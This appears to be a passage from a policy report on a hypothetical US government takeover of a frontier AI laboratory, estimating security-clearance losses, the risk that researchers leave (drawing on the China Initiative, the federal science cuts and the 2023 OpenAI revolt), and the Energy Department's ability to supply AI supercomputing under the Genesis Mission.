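Nobody has published the first two shares for a frontier laboratory, so the example uses assumed values for them. The MacroPolo survey suggests a range for citizenship. If 37 percent of staff took their first degree in the United States and almost none of the others have naturalized, about 40 percent are citizens. If half of the others have naturalized, about 70 percent are.

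The head of the Defense Department's hearings office told NISPPAC that 98 percent of clearance cases end favorably. That figure includes people who were already cleared, and people with obvious problems may never apply. The pessimistic column uses a guess of 85 percent because more of an AI laboratory's staff would have close family abroad. The shares of citizens who refuse to apply, a fifth in the pessimistic column and a twentieth in the optimistic one, are also guesses.

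| | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| US citizens | 700 | 400 |
| Citizens who apply | 665 | 320 |
| Cleared | 652 | 272 |
| Not cleared | 348 | 728 |
| Average wait | 148 days | 243 days |

So the laboratory would keep between about a quarter and two-thirds of its staff on the classified work. In both columns, citizenship accounts for more than four-fifths of the losses. Faster investigations would let the remaining staff start sooner but would hardly change how many the laboratory could clear.

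Cases involving foreign relatives and long stays abroad tend to take much longer than average, and an AI laboratory would have many of them. In early 2018, when the backlog was much worse, Energy Department clearances at the Top Secret level took 385 days.

On the first day of a takeover, hardly anyone at the laboratory would have a security clearance. The government could stop work for five to eight months while it processed clearances, or let uncleared staff keep working with models it considered secret. It would probably let them keep working, much as Los Alamos let staff vouch for one another in 1943. A growing laboratory would always have new staff waiting for clearance. At Anthropic's pace of 200 hires a month, a 243-day wait would leave about 1,600 people in the queue at any time, even if all of them were citizens.

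The vetting system could absorb one laboratory of 1,000 people. The Energy Department's contractors received 9,265 initial decisions at the Top Secret level in 2025, according to the monthly counts in the NISPPAC slides, so 665 more would add about 7 percent. A company of Anthropic's size, with 5,300 employees, would add 40 percent if 70 percent of them applied at once.

### The case for strict vetting

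Prosecutors have brought several cases against AI company employees. In October 2026 the Justice Department charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with planting a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI's security staff found the device on September 30, plugged into the back of a television. According to the department's announcement, quoted in The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device in executive room*, meetings in the room regularly covered sensitive research and dealings with the government, and security staff later found a similar device in a bag Alfozan had left in another room.

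These are allegations. The L.A. Times article *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that investigators recovered no files from the first device's memory card. Alfozan's lawyer disputes the account and notes that prosecutors charged him under a recording statute, not as a foreign agent. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, cited the case when he warned of commercial and state espionage, but he did not call it state-sponsored, according to Asianet Newsable.

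Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020. The rules for a classified laboratory would have kept him out because he was not a citizen. The bar at the weapons laboratories would not have excluded him, since it exempts permanent residents and does not cover Saudi Arabia, and export law would have treated him like an American. Prosecutors say he had no authority to use the room. If the charge is true, vetting only the people who attended the meetings would not have been enough, and the case supports vetting everyone who works in the building.

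In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, with uploading hundreds of files about the company's supercomputing centers to a personal account while secretly working with two companies in China. According to the indictment, as reported in ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology while working with Chinese companies*, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he was there when he was in China. Three other engineers face charges of taking trade secrets from Google and other companies and moving data to places including Iran, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

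Cleared employees have to report foreign travel and outside work for foreigners, and they can lose their clearance for hiding either. Investigators can also consult criminal and intelligence records that a private employer cannot see. Continuous vetting keeps checking people after they are hired, and about 984,000 contractor employees were enrolled in DCSA's program in 2026. A company can monitor its own computers but has no comparable way to learn about an employee's life outside the office.

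The cases support this kind of checking more strongly than they support a citizenship rule. Excluding every non-citizen would remove hundreds of people from the 1,000-person laboratory to stop perhaps one or two of them. It would also miss disloyal citizens, such as the Americans who made up most of the known Soviet spies at wartime Los Alamos.

### Ways to lose fewer people

The government could clear only the people who handle the model weights. Other researchers would submit experiments through software that returned results but did not let them copy the weights. Even the 272 people cleared in the pessimistic case might be enough to guard the weights and oversee the large training runs, provided they had the right skills. But the other 728 would know a lot about the laboratory's methods and could take that knowledge to a rival. This approach works if the government mainly fears theft of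 the finished model.

A second proposal is to split the research. Foreign researchers could test ideas on small models in an unclassified laboratory, and a cleared team would try the best ones at full scale. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, so in principle most of the work could stay unclassified. But gains on small models often disappear at full scale, and the cleared team would have to find out why without help from the researcher who had the idea, because that researcher could not see the results.

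Speeding up naturalization would directly address the largest loss. A permanent resident normally waits five years to apply for citizenship, or three if married to a citizen. Getting the green card can take even longer, particularly for people born in India or China, because Congress caps employment-based green cards by country of birth. Congress has made exceptions. One provision lets up to five people a year naturalize early for extraordinary contributions to national security, and a 1992 law set aside 750 green cards for scientists from the former Soviet Union.

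An exception for AI researchers would have to be much larger than the first of these. If half of the 600 non-citizens in the pessimistic case became citizens, and applied and passed at the same rates as the existing citizens, the laboratory could clear 476 people instead of 272. The new citizens would still need background investigations, and those with parents in China might well fail. Researchers would also have to want American citizenship, which for Chinese and Indian citizens means giving up their own.

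The president could act sooner and without Congress, because the citizenship rule for most clearances comes from an executive order. An amended order could let permanent residents with long records in the United States apply for full clearances, which would help people like the 87 in the Carnegie study. A president would probably find this change hard to defend after the OpenAI case, in which the accused was a permanent resident.

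## Whether researchers leave when the state tightens control

A researcher who could get a clearance might still refuse to work for the state. No government has taken over a frontier AI laboratory, so nobody knows how many would leave. The nearest evidence comes from American scientists whom the government investigated or pushed out of its agencies, and from OpenAI's staff, who threatened to leave together when the board fired their chief executive.

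### The China Initiative, 2018–22

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage. In practice it mostly pursued university scientists of Chinese origin, typically for failing to tell a federal funder about ties to a Chinese institution. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) counts about 150 academics whom the government openly investigated and two dozen whom it charged with crimes. The best known was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year after his arrest, but by then his laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed. The department stopped using the program's name in early 2022.

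Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 Chinese-American academics, nearly all of them professors. Sixty-one percent had thought about leaving the United States, and 42 percent were afraid to conduct research. They report that 72 percent did not feel safe, a figure that combines 51 percent who felt unsafe with 21 percent who were unsure. Even so, 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

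The survey probably overstates the fear. An advocacy group formed in response to Chen's case distributed it through Chinese-American associations, and people affected by the Initiative were more likely to answer. Most respondents had also been insulted outside work in the previous year, so some of their unease had little to do with prosecutors. The survey included no scientists of other backgrounds. A 2021 University of Arizona survey did include them, and found that about 51 percent of scientists of Chinese descent feared government surveillance, compared with about 12 percent of the others. Its response rate was also low, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss.

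Far fewer scientists left than considered leaving. SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain*, a Stanford research center's summary of the published study, reports 19,955 departures from the United States between 2010 and 2021. The study used publication records to identify scientists with Chinese surnames who had started their careers in the United States and later published only from abroad. Annual departures grew from 900 to 2,621 over the period. They rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to mainland China or Hong Kong.

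It is hard to say how much of the rise the Initiative caused, because the departure data compare Chinese scientists only with Chinese scientists in earlier years, when departures were already climbing. In the 2022 version of the study, yearly moves to China total 715 in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021, an increase of 49 percent over the first three years and 40 percent over the next three. The records also end in 2021, so anyone who spent that year in China and later returned still counts as having left.

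Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the number who returned to China was very small relative to the Chinese-American scientific workforce. One was Song-Chun Zhu, a leading computer vision researcher at UCLA. He became dean of an AI institute at Peking University, a post that would have been attractive even without any prosecutions.

Many of those who stayed became more cautious. Among scientists who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research. Scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China mostly stayed, but they published less in the life sciences after the investigations, and their work had less impact.

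Engineers and computer scientists had about twice the odds of being afraid to conduct research that mathematicians and physical scientists had, but they were no more likely to consider moving abroad. Perhaps they knew that American companies would hire them. Nationalizing every AI laboratory would take away much of that alternative.

### The cuts to federal science since 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration set out to shrink the federal workforce by firing recent hires, paying other employees to resign and freezing hiring. Estimates of the loss to science differ because they cover different groups. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science* and Federal News Network's *Federal science agencies facing a ‘generational loss,’ nonprofit says* (2026) count everyone at science-related agencies, including park rangers. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under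 Trump* (Zhang, 2026) focuses on the main research agencies, such as NASA and NIH.

| Group | Period | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All staff of science-related agencies | September 2024 to December 2025 | 94,999 net, or 11.9 percent |
| All staff of science-related agencies | September 2024 to February 2026 | About 118,000 net |
| Staff of the main research agencies | 2025 | More than 15,000 departures |
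| Federal employees with PhDs in science, technology, engineering, math or health | December 2024 to end of 2025 | 10,109 departures |

The journal Science produced the count of PhDs, which is probably the best guide to how many trained researchers left.

Formal layoffs account for few of the departures. Science-related agencies laid off 3,622 people by the end of 2025, less than 4 percent of their net loss of staff. Zhang found 807 layoffs at NIH, many of them in administration, 13 at NASA and none at the Energy Department.

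The government also fired probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in a job and easier to dismiss. The weather and ocean agency NOAA fired hundreds of people in February 2025, about 5 percent of its staff, according to Eos' *State of the Science Federal Workforce* (2026). Nonprofit Quarterly puts the total across the government at more than 25,000. Redactions in the official data hide how many were scientists. A court later ruled the firings illegal but did not order the government to rehire many of them.

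Around 5,000 of those who left the research agencies accepted deferred resignation, which let them stop working and still receive full pay for several months. This program accounted for 63 percent of the year's departures at NASA, but only about 80 of more than 700 at the standards agency NIST. The remaining departures include ordinary resignations, retirements and the dismissals.

Most people chose to leave on paper, but in *Trauma, Not Dignity* Moynihan disputes that the choice was real, using a 2026 survey of more than 2,000 former career employees from across the government. Of those who took the deferred resignation offer, 57 percent said they had no genuine choice, and 79 percent said they would probably still be in government without the program and the conditions around it. Only about one in seven respondents said they had resigned voluntarily. The sample was not random, and people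 with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Newhouse (2026) reports in *‘Exit survey’ of former feds finds fears of civil service politicization under* that many respondents would nevertheless return to their agencies.

Nobody has systematically tracked where federal workers went, according to Axios' *Where federal workers landed after Trump's purge* (2026). The most detailed evidence comes from a volunteer survey of about 300 fired probationary workers, a third of whom had doctorates. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that 21 percent of them were unemployed in January 2026, and that 49 percent of those with jobs were earning significantly less. But Mother Jones' *DOGE ended on July 4, but the workers whose lives Musk upended* (2026) puts unemployment in the same survey at almost 17 percent, and adds that about 40 percent had searched for at least six months. The organizers found respondents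 largely through their own networks.

There seems to be no count of how many researchers moved abroad, only surveys of their intentions. In March 2025, 75 percent of the scientists who answered a poll by the journal Nature said they were considering leaving the United States. In a survey of doctoral students and postdocs in biomedical laboratories that month, almost a quarter of those who had expected to stay in the country no longer thought it likely, according to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026). Respondents had to recall their expectations from six months earlier, which may have exaggerated the change.

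These departures are poor evidence of how researchers would respond to a takeover, because the government wanted people to go. The scientists also had weak job options elsewhere, whereas most AI researchers would raise their pay by leaving a state laboratory. Moynihan notes that employees with marketable skills had the most reason to take the buyout, and a state laboratory that cut pay would probably lose its most marketable researchers first.

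The cuts may also make later recruitment harder. About 82 percent of the fired workers in the volunteer survey had no trust at all in the leaders of their former agency. A contractor-operated laboratory would be somewhat insulated, since these figures cover the officials who oversee it but not its researchers. The Energy Department lost 15 percent of its own staff.

### The revolt at OpenAI

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, quit in protest. By Monday, Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had announced that the two would lead its new AI research team, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

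OpenAI's employees then threatened in a letter to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 had signed it, The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported. One was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member who had helped remove Altman. The letter said Microsoft had promised everyone a position, according to SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*. Jones's *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (2023) reported that the software company Salesforce was also trying to hire them. Altman was back within days, most of the board left, and the mass move to Microsoft never happened.

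The revolt shows how quickly a whole laboratory can organize to leave. A team that moves together keeps most of its tacit knowledge, whereas someone who resigns alone loses the colleagues who make his knowledge useful. Oppenheimer recruited entire groups for Los Alamos for much the same reason. OpenAI's staff also had an unusually good place to go, because Microsoft already supplied the company's computing and had a license to its technology. The team could have resumed work there without rebuilding everything.

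Signing the letter did not oblige anyone to leave, however. Business Insider later reported that many employees had not wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was in doubt without Altman. Investors were trying to bring him back, and Microsoft had signalled that it would not object, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The letter was therefore partly a bargaining move by people who wanted their old company restored.

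A government would be harder to bargain with than OpenAI's small board. It could keep the weights and the computing cluster, and it could bar Microsoft from using its license to OpenAI's technology or take over Microsoft's AI laboratory too. If it honored the employees' shares, they would protect their money by staying. Most scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore stayed through the change of contractor in 2006–07, when their work hardly changed and no rival was bidding for them. We can't tell from the OpenAI revolt whether a government takeover would resemble that revolt or the change of contractor at the weapons laboratories.

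### Why a few departures can cost so much

When leading researchers leave a laboratory, the colleagues who stay can also become less productive. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the collaborators of 112 leading academic scientists who died early and unexpectedly. Deaths make a useful test because, unlike resignations, they are not usually a result of existing trouble at the laboratory. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent on average and did not recover.

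Suppose a research leader who works closely with 40 people leaves an AI laboratory. If their output then falls by 5 to 8 percent, the laboratory loses the work of two to three more researchers. Azoulay and colleagues found that the loss depended more on shared ideas than on working in the same place, so it could reach several of the laboratory's teams. A researcher who joins a competitor does further damage, because he takes his knowledge there and can recruit his old colleagues.

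Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares how wartime bombing and the Nazi government's dismissals of scientists affected whole departments at German and Austrian universities. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, four times as much as losing 10 percent of its buildings. The bombed departments recovered, but the effect of the dismissals lasted for decades. Losing star scientists did the most harm, because they had attracted other good scientists.

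A government that takes over a laboratory can be sure of getting its buildings and chips, but not its people. Machines matter far more to AI than they did to university science in the 1930s, so the comparison probably overstates how much an AI laboratory would lose if the same share of its researchers left. Documentation and shared code also help others continue a departed colleague's work. Losing researchers can sometimes let in new ideas, since outsiders tend to publish more in a field after its leading scientist dies. But a laboratory competing with rivals may not have time to wait for those ideas, and a few vacancies were enough to delay the Psyche mission.

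### If the state took over every laboratory

If the state took over every American laboratory, researchers who left could join chip companies, trading firms or universities, or start companies in parts of AI the state had left alone. Many could afford to retire. Those who wanted to keep training frontier models would have to go abroad, where there is less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked was in the United States.

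Foreign-born researchers would find moving abroad easiest, and the clearance rules would already be pushing many of them out. About 87 percent of the Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2005 and 2015 intended to stay in the United States. If later students expected to work in a laboratory they could not freely leave, fewer might come or stay, and the state would have fewer researchers to recruit.

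California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor, though Congress could override that. When Michigan began enforcing non-competes in 1985, inventors there changed employers less often, particularly specialists in narrow fields, but more of them moved to states that did not enforce them. If the government owned every domestic laboratory, non-competes would mainly keep researchers out of domestic start-ups, and American courts would struggle to enforce them against a company in Paris or Beijing. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some staff in Britain not to work for up to a year before joining a rival. This keeps secrets from rivals while they are fresh, but the laboratory gets no work for the salaries it pays.

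Retention payments would keep some researchers, but a uniform bonus is an expensive way to do it. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 researchers would stay at their existing pay, 200 would need another $1 million a year, and 100 would need another $5 million. Paying everyone a $1 million bonus would cost $1 billion a year and keep 900 of them. Keeping the last 100 would mean paying everyone $5 million, which adds $4 billion a year, or $40 million for each of those 100. Individual offers could keep all 1,000 for $700 million a year, but officials would have to know what each person would accept, and everyone would have a reason to threaten to leave. If bonuses are paid on fixed dates, many researchers may also resign the day after each payment.

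China already restricts foreign travel by some AI researchers. The US government can revoke a citizen's passport on national security grounds, but the constitutional ban on involuntary servitude would prevent it from making anyone work. Export rules could also discourage researchers from working abroad, with less force. In 2022 the Commerce Department barred Americans, including permanent residents, from helping to make advanced chips in China without a license, and some left Chinese companies. A similar rule for AI would close off many foreign jobs but would do little to stop a French researcher who had returned to France. Announcing travel limits in advance would also give people a reason to leave before the limits took effect.

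Even if these measures stopped everyone from leaving, they could reduce the value of the work. A researcher could keep coming to the office but withhold her best ideas without her manager knowing. She might also avoid risky experiments or stop helping colleagues, much as scientists under the China Initiative avoided grants and collaborations. Scientists at Los Alamos worked very hard despite living behind a fence and having their mail read, but most had chosen to go there, and many were afraid that Germany would build the bomb first.

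## Energy Department supercomputers, from Aurora to the Genesis Mission

Researchers who stayed at a nationalized laboratory would expect at least as much computing power as they had before. The Energy Department is the agency most likely to supply it, because it buys the government's largest computers. It owns three of the four fastest machines in the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) lists El Capitan at Livermore second, Frontier at Oak Ridge third and Aurora at Argonne, near Chicago, fourth, behind a Chinese machine. The ranking is a poor guide to who has the most computing power, because AI companies mostly don't submit their clusters.

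All three are exascale machines, able to do a billion billion high-precision calculations a second (an exaflop). The department ordered them through its normal procedures, for scientific simulation, before ChatGPT existed. It has been trying a different approach for AI machines since October 2025.

### How the department buys a supercomputer

A purchase starts with a statement of mission need, in which officials explain what the existing machines cannot do. Once the department's leaders approve it, staff compare options, estimate a range of costs and write a request for proposals. The request includes test programs that the new machine must run at a stated speed. Laboratories often buy together. In April 2018 the department asked for bids on up to three exascale machines, worth as much as $1.8 billion in total.

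Vendors usually bid with chips that do not exist yet, so the department also pays for some of the development. The Exascale Computing Project's *“Forward” Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence* describes a series of such partnerships. In the last one before the exascale machines, the department gave six companies $258 million starting in 2017, and the companies had to cover at least 40 percent of the total cost.

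While the vendor develops the chips, the laboratory prepares the building. Livermore spent about $100 million to raise the power supply of its computing complex from 45 to 85 megawatts before El Capitan arrived. After installation, staff run acceptance tests to check that the machine gives correct answers, reaches the promised speed and keeps running. The vendor gets its final payments only if the machine passes. This stage can take months, because a machine with tens of millions of parts nearly always has something broken. In late 2022, Frontier's managers were still seeing hardware failures every few hours.

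Scientists then compete for time. The largest program, INCITE, gives out about 60 percent of the hours on Frontier and Aurora. It takes applications once a year, in spring and early summer, and successful applicants start the following January. The weapons program has exclusive use of El Capitan. By contrast, managers at a frontier AI laboratory can give most of a cluster to one training run for months, and can reverse that decision the next day.

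Frontier took five years from the request for proposals to full use by scientists in April 2023. Oak Ridge's next large machine, Discovery, should take about as long, since the request went out in 2023 and delivery is expected in 2028. Telecom Live's *To meld AI with supercomputers* says government laboratories often needed five years or more for machines of this kind, while Amazon, Microsoft and xAI installed large AI systems in months.

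### Aurora, Frontier and El Capitan

Argonne announced Aurora in April 2015. Intel was the main contractor, and the supercomputer maker Cray was to build the machine. They promised 0.18 exaflops in 2018 for about $200 million. The design depended on a future Intel processor, which Intel cancelled in 2017. The department agreed on a new design with Intel rather than seeking new bids. The new design was for an exascale machine in 2021 with a different chip, and the price rose to more than $500 million.

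The new chips were late as well, because Intel had trouble manufacturing them. Workers at Argonne installed the last of Aurora's roughly 10,000 blades, the trays that hold the processors, in June 2023. By then Intel had cancelled the planned successor to the main chip.

| | Aurora | Frontier | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Argonne | Oak Ridge | Livermore |
| Chip supplier | Intel | AMD | AMD |
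| Announced price | $200 million, then over $500 million | About $600 million | About $600 million |
| First planned date | 2018, then 2021 | 2021 | Late 2022 |
| Ranked above one exaflop | June 2024 | June 2022 | November 2024 |

Aurora reached its first users more than six years after the original date and about three years after the revised date of 2021, though it is about ten times as powerful as the machine Argonne first ordered. Frontier arrived roughly on schedule, and El Capitan was between one and two years late.

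Intel bore much of the direct loss. It warned investors in late 2021 of a charge of about $300 million in its federal business, which the trade press attributed to Aurora. The department had limited its own loss by agreeing on a price and tying payments to delivery. Scientists lost several years of computing on the new machine, and Argonne had to buy a smaller one, Polaris, so they could prepare their programs. A similar contract would protect an AI laboratory's budget, but it would not make up for the delay if competitors had meanwhile trained two or three generations of models.

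Buying from several suppliers limited the damage. In the joint purchase that produced the first Aurora contract, the department required Oak Ridge and Argonne to choose different designs. Oak Ridge and Livermore chose IBM machines with Nvidia chips and received them in 2018, the year Aurora was due. Frontier, which uses AMD chips, later became the first American exascale machine while Argonne was still waiting for Intel. If the department had ordered everything from Intel, it would have had no exascale machine until 2024.

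Using several suppliers as insurance costs money, because a program tuned for one company's chips usually needs rewriting to run well on another's. The department spent about $1.8 billion on the Exascale Computing Project, much of it to get scientific software ready for the new machines. It also had less variety in suppliers than it seems, since AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which had bought Cray, supplied both Frontier and El Capitan. For the next generation, the department has added Nvidia. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* reports that Los Alamos will get two HPE machines with Nvidia chips, while Discovery will again use AMD's.

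### Why an exascale machine is not an AI cluster

Physics simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AI training works well with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and chips can process many more of those at once. Lux, an AI machine that Oak Ridge opened in November 2026, has a peak speed of 0.317 exaflops with 64-bit numbers and 126 times that, 40 exaflops, with 4-bit numbers, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). So an AI machine advertised at thousands of exaflops is not thousands of times as powerful as Frontier.

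The exascale machines can train AI models. In 2023 researchers at Oak Ridge ran short tests of a model with a trillion weights on part of Frontier and reached about 32 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, which is respectable. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy the whole of Frontier for about eight months. Frontier, El Capitan and Aurora together are equivalent to roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, judging by the chip makers' peak figures for 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 7 percent of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025.

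Most scientists do not need to train anything that large. Glenn Lockwood, a computing engineer who had left one of the department's laboratories for Microsoft, has written the most detailed criticism of how the department buys computers. In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...* (2024), he complained that department experts talk about trillion-weight models for science and then point to the success of models with a few billion weights, which take a couple of hours to train. He told the department to decide which kind it wanted, because the two have little in common.

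The department could build an excellent scientific model, such as one that predicts the structure of a new alloy, without showing whether it could train a rival to Claude or ChatGPT.

### Equinox and Solstice

On October 28, 2025, the department announced plans for two AI supercomputers at Argonne with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000. In *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), the department promised that Solstice would be the largest AI supercomputer at any of its laboratories. Construction of Equinox was to begin immediately, with delivery in 2026, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. HotHardware expected delivery in the first half of 2026, according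 to its article *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer*.

Reports of progress since then conflict. In May 2026 gentic.news, citing a public talk by Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Nvidia's Ian Buck, reported that Equinox was being set up and that Solstice would now use Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. But at the end of June, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages". In mid-November Oak Ridge called its Lux the first major addition to the department's computing for the Genesis Mission, the AI program that Equinox and Solstice are also meant to serve, which suggests that Equinox had not yet opened. It seems likely that neither machine was available to researchers by the start of December 2026.

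It is also unclear who will own Solstice. In July Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help build, finance and use a center with 100,000 AI chips on its land. The size and place match Solstice, so this is probably the same project or its successor. The laboratory wanted private investors to pay for most of it and estimated that the first phase would need at least $6 billion in its first 18 months, according to Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*. That is ten times the price of Frontier. Nvidia had agreed to supply chips, but Argonne was still looking for a partner to assemble the system or provide the infrastructure.

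Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) adds that outside organizations could co-fund the center or reserve time on it. Argonne also asked how a group of universities and medical centers might share it. In its reply, CASC (2026), a coalition of university computing centers, warned that even the best hardware would serve the country badly if the process for getting access were slow and opaque.

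Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, offered what he called speculation about the business model. The department has undeveloped land with access to power beside its laboratories, including 110 acres at Argonne that could support up to a gigawatt. A cloud company might build there, sell most of the computing to commercial customers and give the department a share in return for the site. The department might then spend its money on space, power and cooling for a computer it didn't own.

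Lux already works partly like this. AMD contributed some of the money and gets about half of the machine's time. This sharing is reasonable for open science, but it would be a poor fit for a secret AI laboratory, because commercial customers and the cloud company's staff would be working on the same site, perhaps on the same machine, as people trying to protect model weights from spies.

### Compared with xAI's Colossus

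Elon Musk's company xAI built the first Colossus in a disused appliance factory in Memphis in 2024. The company says the project took 122 days. Lockwood notes that less than three weeks of that time passed between the first rack of computers and the first job.

| Machine | AI chips | Power | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus (xAI) | 100,000, later doubled | About 150 megawatts at first | Built in 122 days |
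| Colossus 2 (xAI) | 550,000 announced for the first phase | About a gigawatt | Running about ten months after xAI bought the building, according to Musk |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Over 100,000 used for one model | About 1.2 gigawatts for the site | In use |
| Lux (Oak Ridge) | Over 4,000 | Not announced | Opened about 13 months after its announcement |
| Equinox (Argonne) | 10,000 | Not announced | Probably not open after 13 months |
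| Solstice (Argonne) | 100,000 | Perhaps 200 megawatts, judging by the chips | Probably still raising money after 13 months |

Abilene may be the fairest comparison for Solstice, because it had the same supplier. According to a company announcement in Investing News Network's *NVIDIA and Oracle Expand NVIDIA Vera Rubin to Multi-Gigawatt Scale*, OpenAI trained and served its GPT-6 Astra model there on more than 100,000 Blackwell chips in an Oracle cluster. Oracle and Nvidia could evidently deliver a machine of Solstice's size to a customer with the money and the site ready.

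Some of xAI's speed came from advantages that a federal agency would find hard to copy. xAI did not have to hold a competition for the contract. It also started with very little grid power and brought in gas turbines, running some before it had air permits for them. A federal project would normally need an environmental review first, though a president could shorten it.

Private builders have delays too. In early 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped a 600-megawatt extension at Abilene. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* describes failed financing talks, winter weather that knocked out some of the liquid cooling, and a wait of about a year for power, by which time a newer generation of chips would be on sale. OpenAI moved the capacity to other sites. The department would have more trouble moving a project it had promised to one laboratory and that laboratory's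 members of Congress.

### The Genesis Mission's first year

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. The aim is to double the productivity of American science within a decade by connecting supercomputers, AI models, research data and automated laboratories. Officials compared it to the Manhattan Project.

By October 2026 the program had selected 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The 12 largest of the new awards total $159 million, or about $13 million each. One team will build a computer replica of an experimental fusion machine, another will collect data on the structure of RNA, and a third will design enzymes. These awards pay for research tools in particular fields and would not produce a general-purpose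 model like the ones AI companies build, although the department now calls this work "super intelligence for science".

About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and industry has committed another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. OpenAI planned to spend $2.5 billion on computing about every 18 days in 2026. Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that Microsoft is contributing $60 million, two-thirds of it in cloud credits spread over three years, and calls the contribution a drop in the bucket.

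Companies, universities and laboratories have also joined a Genesis Mission Consortium. It is the closest thing the United States has to a government-led AI consortium, but its members keep their researchers and their best models. Members choose what to contribute, which makes joining easy but gives the department little power to direct them.

Accounts differ on how much of the $5 billion is new money. The department announced $320 million in December 2025, but Lockwood found that some of the programs it covered were older than Genesis. He understood that another $293 million, announced in March 2026, had come from other research offices' budgets. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds.

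For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft in November would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. At the time, the department was funded by a continuing resolution due to expire on December 11. Gil told FedScoop that the program was making good progress but was "limited by funding", and that he had no bigger priority than persuading Congress.

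Argonne wants $6 billion for the first 18 months of its new center, which is almost 13 times Genesis's annual budget at the Senate's figure. This probably explains why Argonne turned to private investors.

### Chips, power and yearly budgets

A company planning a large cluster commits to power, buildings and chips years in advance, as Anthropic has done with Amazon. A federal agency cannot do the same, because the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated. The department's research money does not usually expire at the end of the year, but officials do not know how much Congress will appropriate next.

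An agency can sign a lease for several years if each year's payment depends on Congress providing the money. The supplier then takes on the risk that Congress won't, and can be expected to charge for it. Suppose a supplier wants $5 billion from a five-year lease and thinks that in each year after the first there is a 10 percent chance that the payments stop for good. At $1 billion a year, the revenue it can expect, in billions, is:

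1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ ≈ 4.1

The supplier would have to charge about 22 percent more for its expected payment to equal the full $5 billion. The actual premium would be smaller when chips are scarce, because the supplier could rent them to another customer. It would be larger if the cluster were on a secure government site where no other customer could use it.

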